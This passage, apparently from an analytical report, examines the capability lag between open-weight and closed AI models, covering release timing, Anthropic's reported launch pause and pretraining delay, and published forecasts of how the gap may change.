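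The comparison is loose because Lifland modelled a leading laboratory with far more compute than most open developers have, and today's lag already includes some of the slowdown from waiting. Open developers can also use public closed models for much of their programming, where the terms allow it. Still, it is fairly clear that while AI's contribution to research is growing, the developers with the best internal models benefit first and everyone else's relative pace falls. That pace could return to 1 later if the contribution levelled off and the others caught up with the methods.

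A waiting period imposed only on closed developers would slow progress at the closed frontier and raise the relative pace of open developers. That advantage would be smaller if the rule also covered Meta or Amazon.

### Released models and internal models

A closed developer can widen or narrow the measured gap by changing when it releases its models. If closed developers' internal models are four months ahead of their public ones, an open model six months behind the public models is ten months behind the internal ones.

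In November 2026, Anthropic announced voluntary measures that affect the two frontiers differently. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company has paused model launches, delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, and adopted an experimental 14-day wait before using any frontier-advancing model for capabilities research.

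| Measure | Effect on released models | Effect on internal models |
|---|---|---|
| Pause in launches | immediate delay | none directly |
| Pretraining delay of at least six weeks | later delay | delay to the next model |
| 14-day wait before use in research | small later delay | slightly slower research |

Of these, the pause in launches could distort the measured gap most. If every closed developer stopped launching models for three months but kept developing them, open models would continue to improve while the best public closed models stayed the same. The measured capability gap would shrink, and the measured lag would fall later, when open models matched the best closed model launched before the pause. Yet open models would be no closer to the closed developers' internal models. Anthropic's pause alone would distort the gap much less, because OpenAI and Google can still launch better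 models.

The pretraining delay slows Anthropic's progress, but how much is disputed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei says slowing down is necessary at this stage of AI development, but he rejects a full stop. He calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race between companies that are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland's model gives a median delay to dangerous capabilities of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low.

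Projections of months and projections of years can both be right because they measure different things. Anthropic's next model may arrive six weeks later than planned, but the company's researchers keep working in the meantime and can use what they learn in the later training run. Even a full six-week halt of the closed frontier would set it back only about 1.6 ECI points at the current rate of progress, which is small compared with the effect of adding or removing a single open developer.

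Anthropic introduced the delay to better secure its weights and improve the model's alignment, and Lotz reports that the company would extend it if necessary. Longer delays at several companies could considerably increase the pace of open developers relative to closed ones. But they would also leave open developers without new closed models to distil from, so the gain might not last.

### What published forecasts assume

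None of the forecasts discussed below estimates the lag after the leading developers stop releasing models. The projections in the tables above are calculated from the formula, and there is no published forecast to check them against. Most published judgements assume that the leading developers will keep releasing models, and many describe something other than the lag.

In February 2026, Lambert thought by far the most likely outcome was for the best open models to stay six to nine months behind the best closed ones. He saw the gap as steady at about six months, so his forecast implies a relative pace of about 1. His range is longer than most release-day lags because he suspected that public indices represent the real frontier poorly. He expected open models to stay closest in coding, where developers have plenty of public code to train on and can check results automatically.

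Lambert's range can serve as a starting lag. Adding the 84 days that separated Ergo from Kimi K3.1 Pro in December gives a lag of about 9 to 12 months for scenario B, if the remaining developers keep pace.

A few months later, he was less optimistic about open models in his newsletter, Interconnects. He predicted that American closed developers would clearly pull ahead even if open developers kept releasing models, partly because he expected Chinese developers to struggle for funding.

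The other, technical reason was that products such as Claude Code and Codex give closed developers a stream of real tasks, and the companies may be able to train their models directly on users' feedback. Open-weight developers often lack this data because other companies run their models for customers.

This forecast implies a relative pace below 1 while the leading releasers are still publishing. If Moonshot AI and the others slowed down first, the remaining developers would be closer to them when the releases stopped, so the first-day loss would be smaller. The total lag could be just as long, but less of it would be due to the stop.

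The forecasting service FutureSearch gave a 13% chance that an open-weight model would hold first place on a major general index for at least a quarter of 2027, or 91 days in total. It gave an open model a 35–45% chance of reaching first place at all, so roughly one in three of those cases would last long enough. The median lead lasts only about seven weeks.

FutureSearch forecasts the chance of eliminating the lag, so even a very low probability would be compatible with a two-month lag. The forecast also relies on the possibility that competition among DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.ai and Moonshot AI could produce a leader. Without them, the chance would presumably be much lower. The forecast dates from mid-year and treats GLM-5.2 as the best open model, so it does not reflect progress from Kimi K3 onwards.

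Amodei gives a longer lag than most public indices. In a passage quoted by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, he writes that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. The range would make sense if it included unreleased models, because a public lag of three to six months plus four months of internal lead comes to seven to ten months. But it describes the gap between countries, so it could remain accurate even if every Chinese developer stopped publishing weights.

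Withers (2024), writing for the think tank CNAS in *Response to NTIA Request for Comment*, argued that rising costs and secrecy might lengthen the lag between closed models and comparable open ones. Costs and secrecy have both increased since, but the lag has not grown steadily, largely because Chinese developers financed large training runs and published their methods. If those developers stopped, much of what has offset the rising costs and secrecy would be gone, so Withers's reasoning may apply better then than it did in 2024.

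| Source | Judgement | Leading releasers continue? | Implied relative pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lambert, February 2026 | lag of 6–9 months | yes | about 1 |
| Interconnects, mid-2026 | closed developers draw ahead | yes, with less money | below 1 |
| FutureSearch, mid-2026 | 13% chance of an open model leading for a quarter of 2027 | yes | none given |
| Amodei, November 2026 | Chinese models rarely more than 6–12 months behind | not relevant | none given |
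| Withers, April 2024 | lag may grow | not considered | below 1 |

Policy analysts have concentrated on whether releases will stop. *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier* (Fedasiuk, 2026), published by the American Enterprise Institute, argues that China's most powerful models are unlikely to remain freely downloadable. In October, CNAS (2026) introduced *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* by describing Beijing's draft export controls as a potential shift in its long support for open-weight models. These judgements affect how likely scenario B is, but neither provides a starting lag or a relative pace.

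The length of a stop is just as uncertain. Interconnects argues that bans on open models are impossible to enforce in practice, because training a model somewhat behind the frontier costs little compared with running AI services at scale. It expects that if the United States banned open models above some compute threshold, another country would eventually train and release one. The same could happen after a Chinese halt. If a new developer released a model six months behind the closed frontier, the lag would immediately fall back to six months, even if it had grown to two years.
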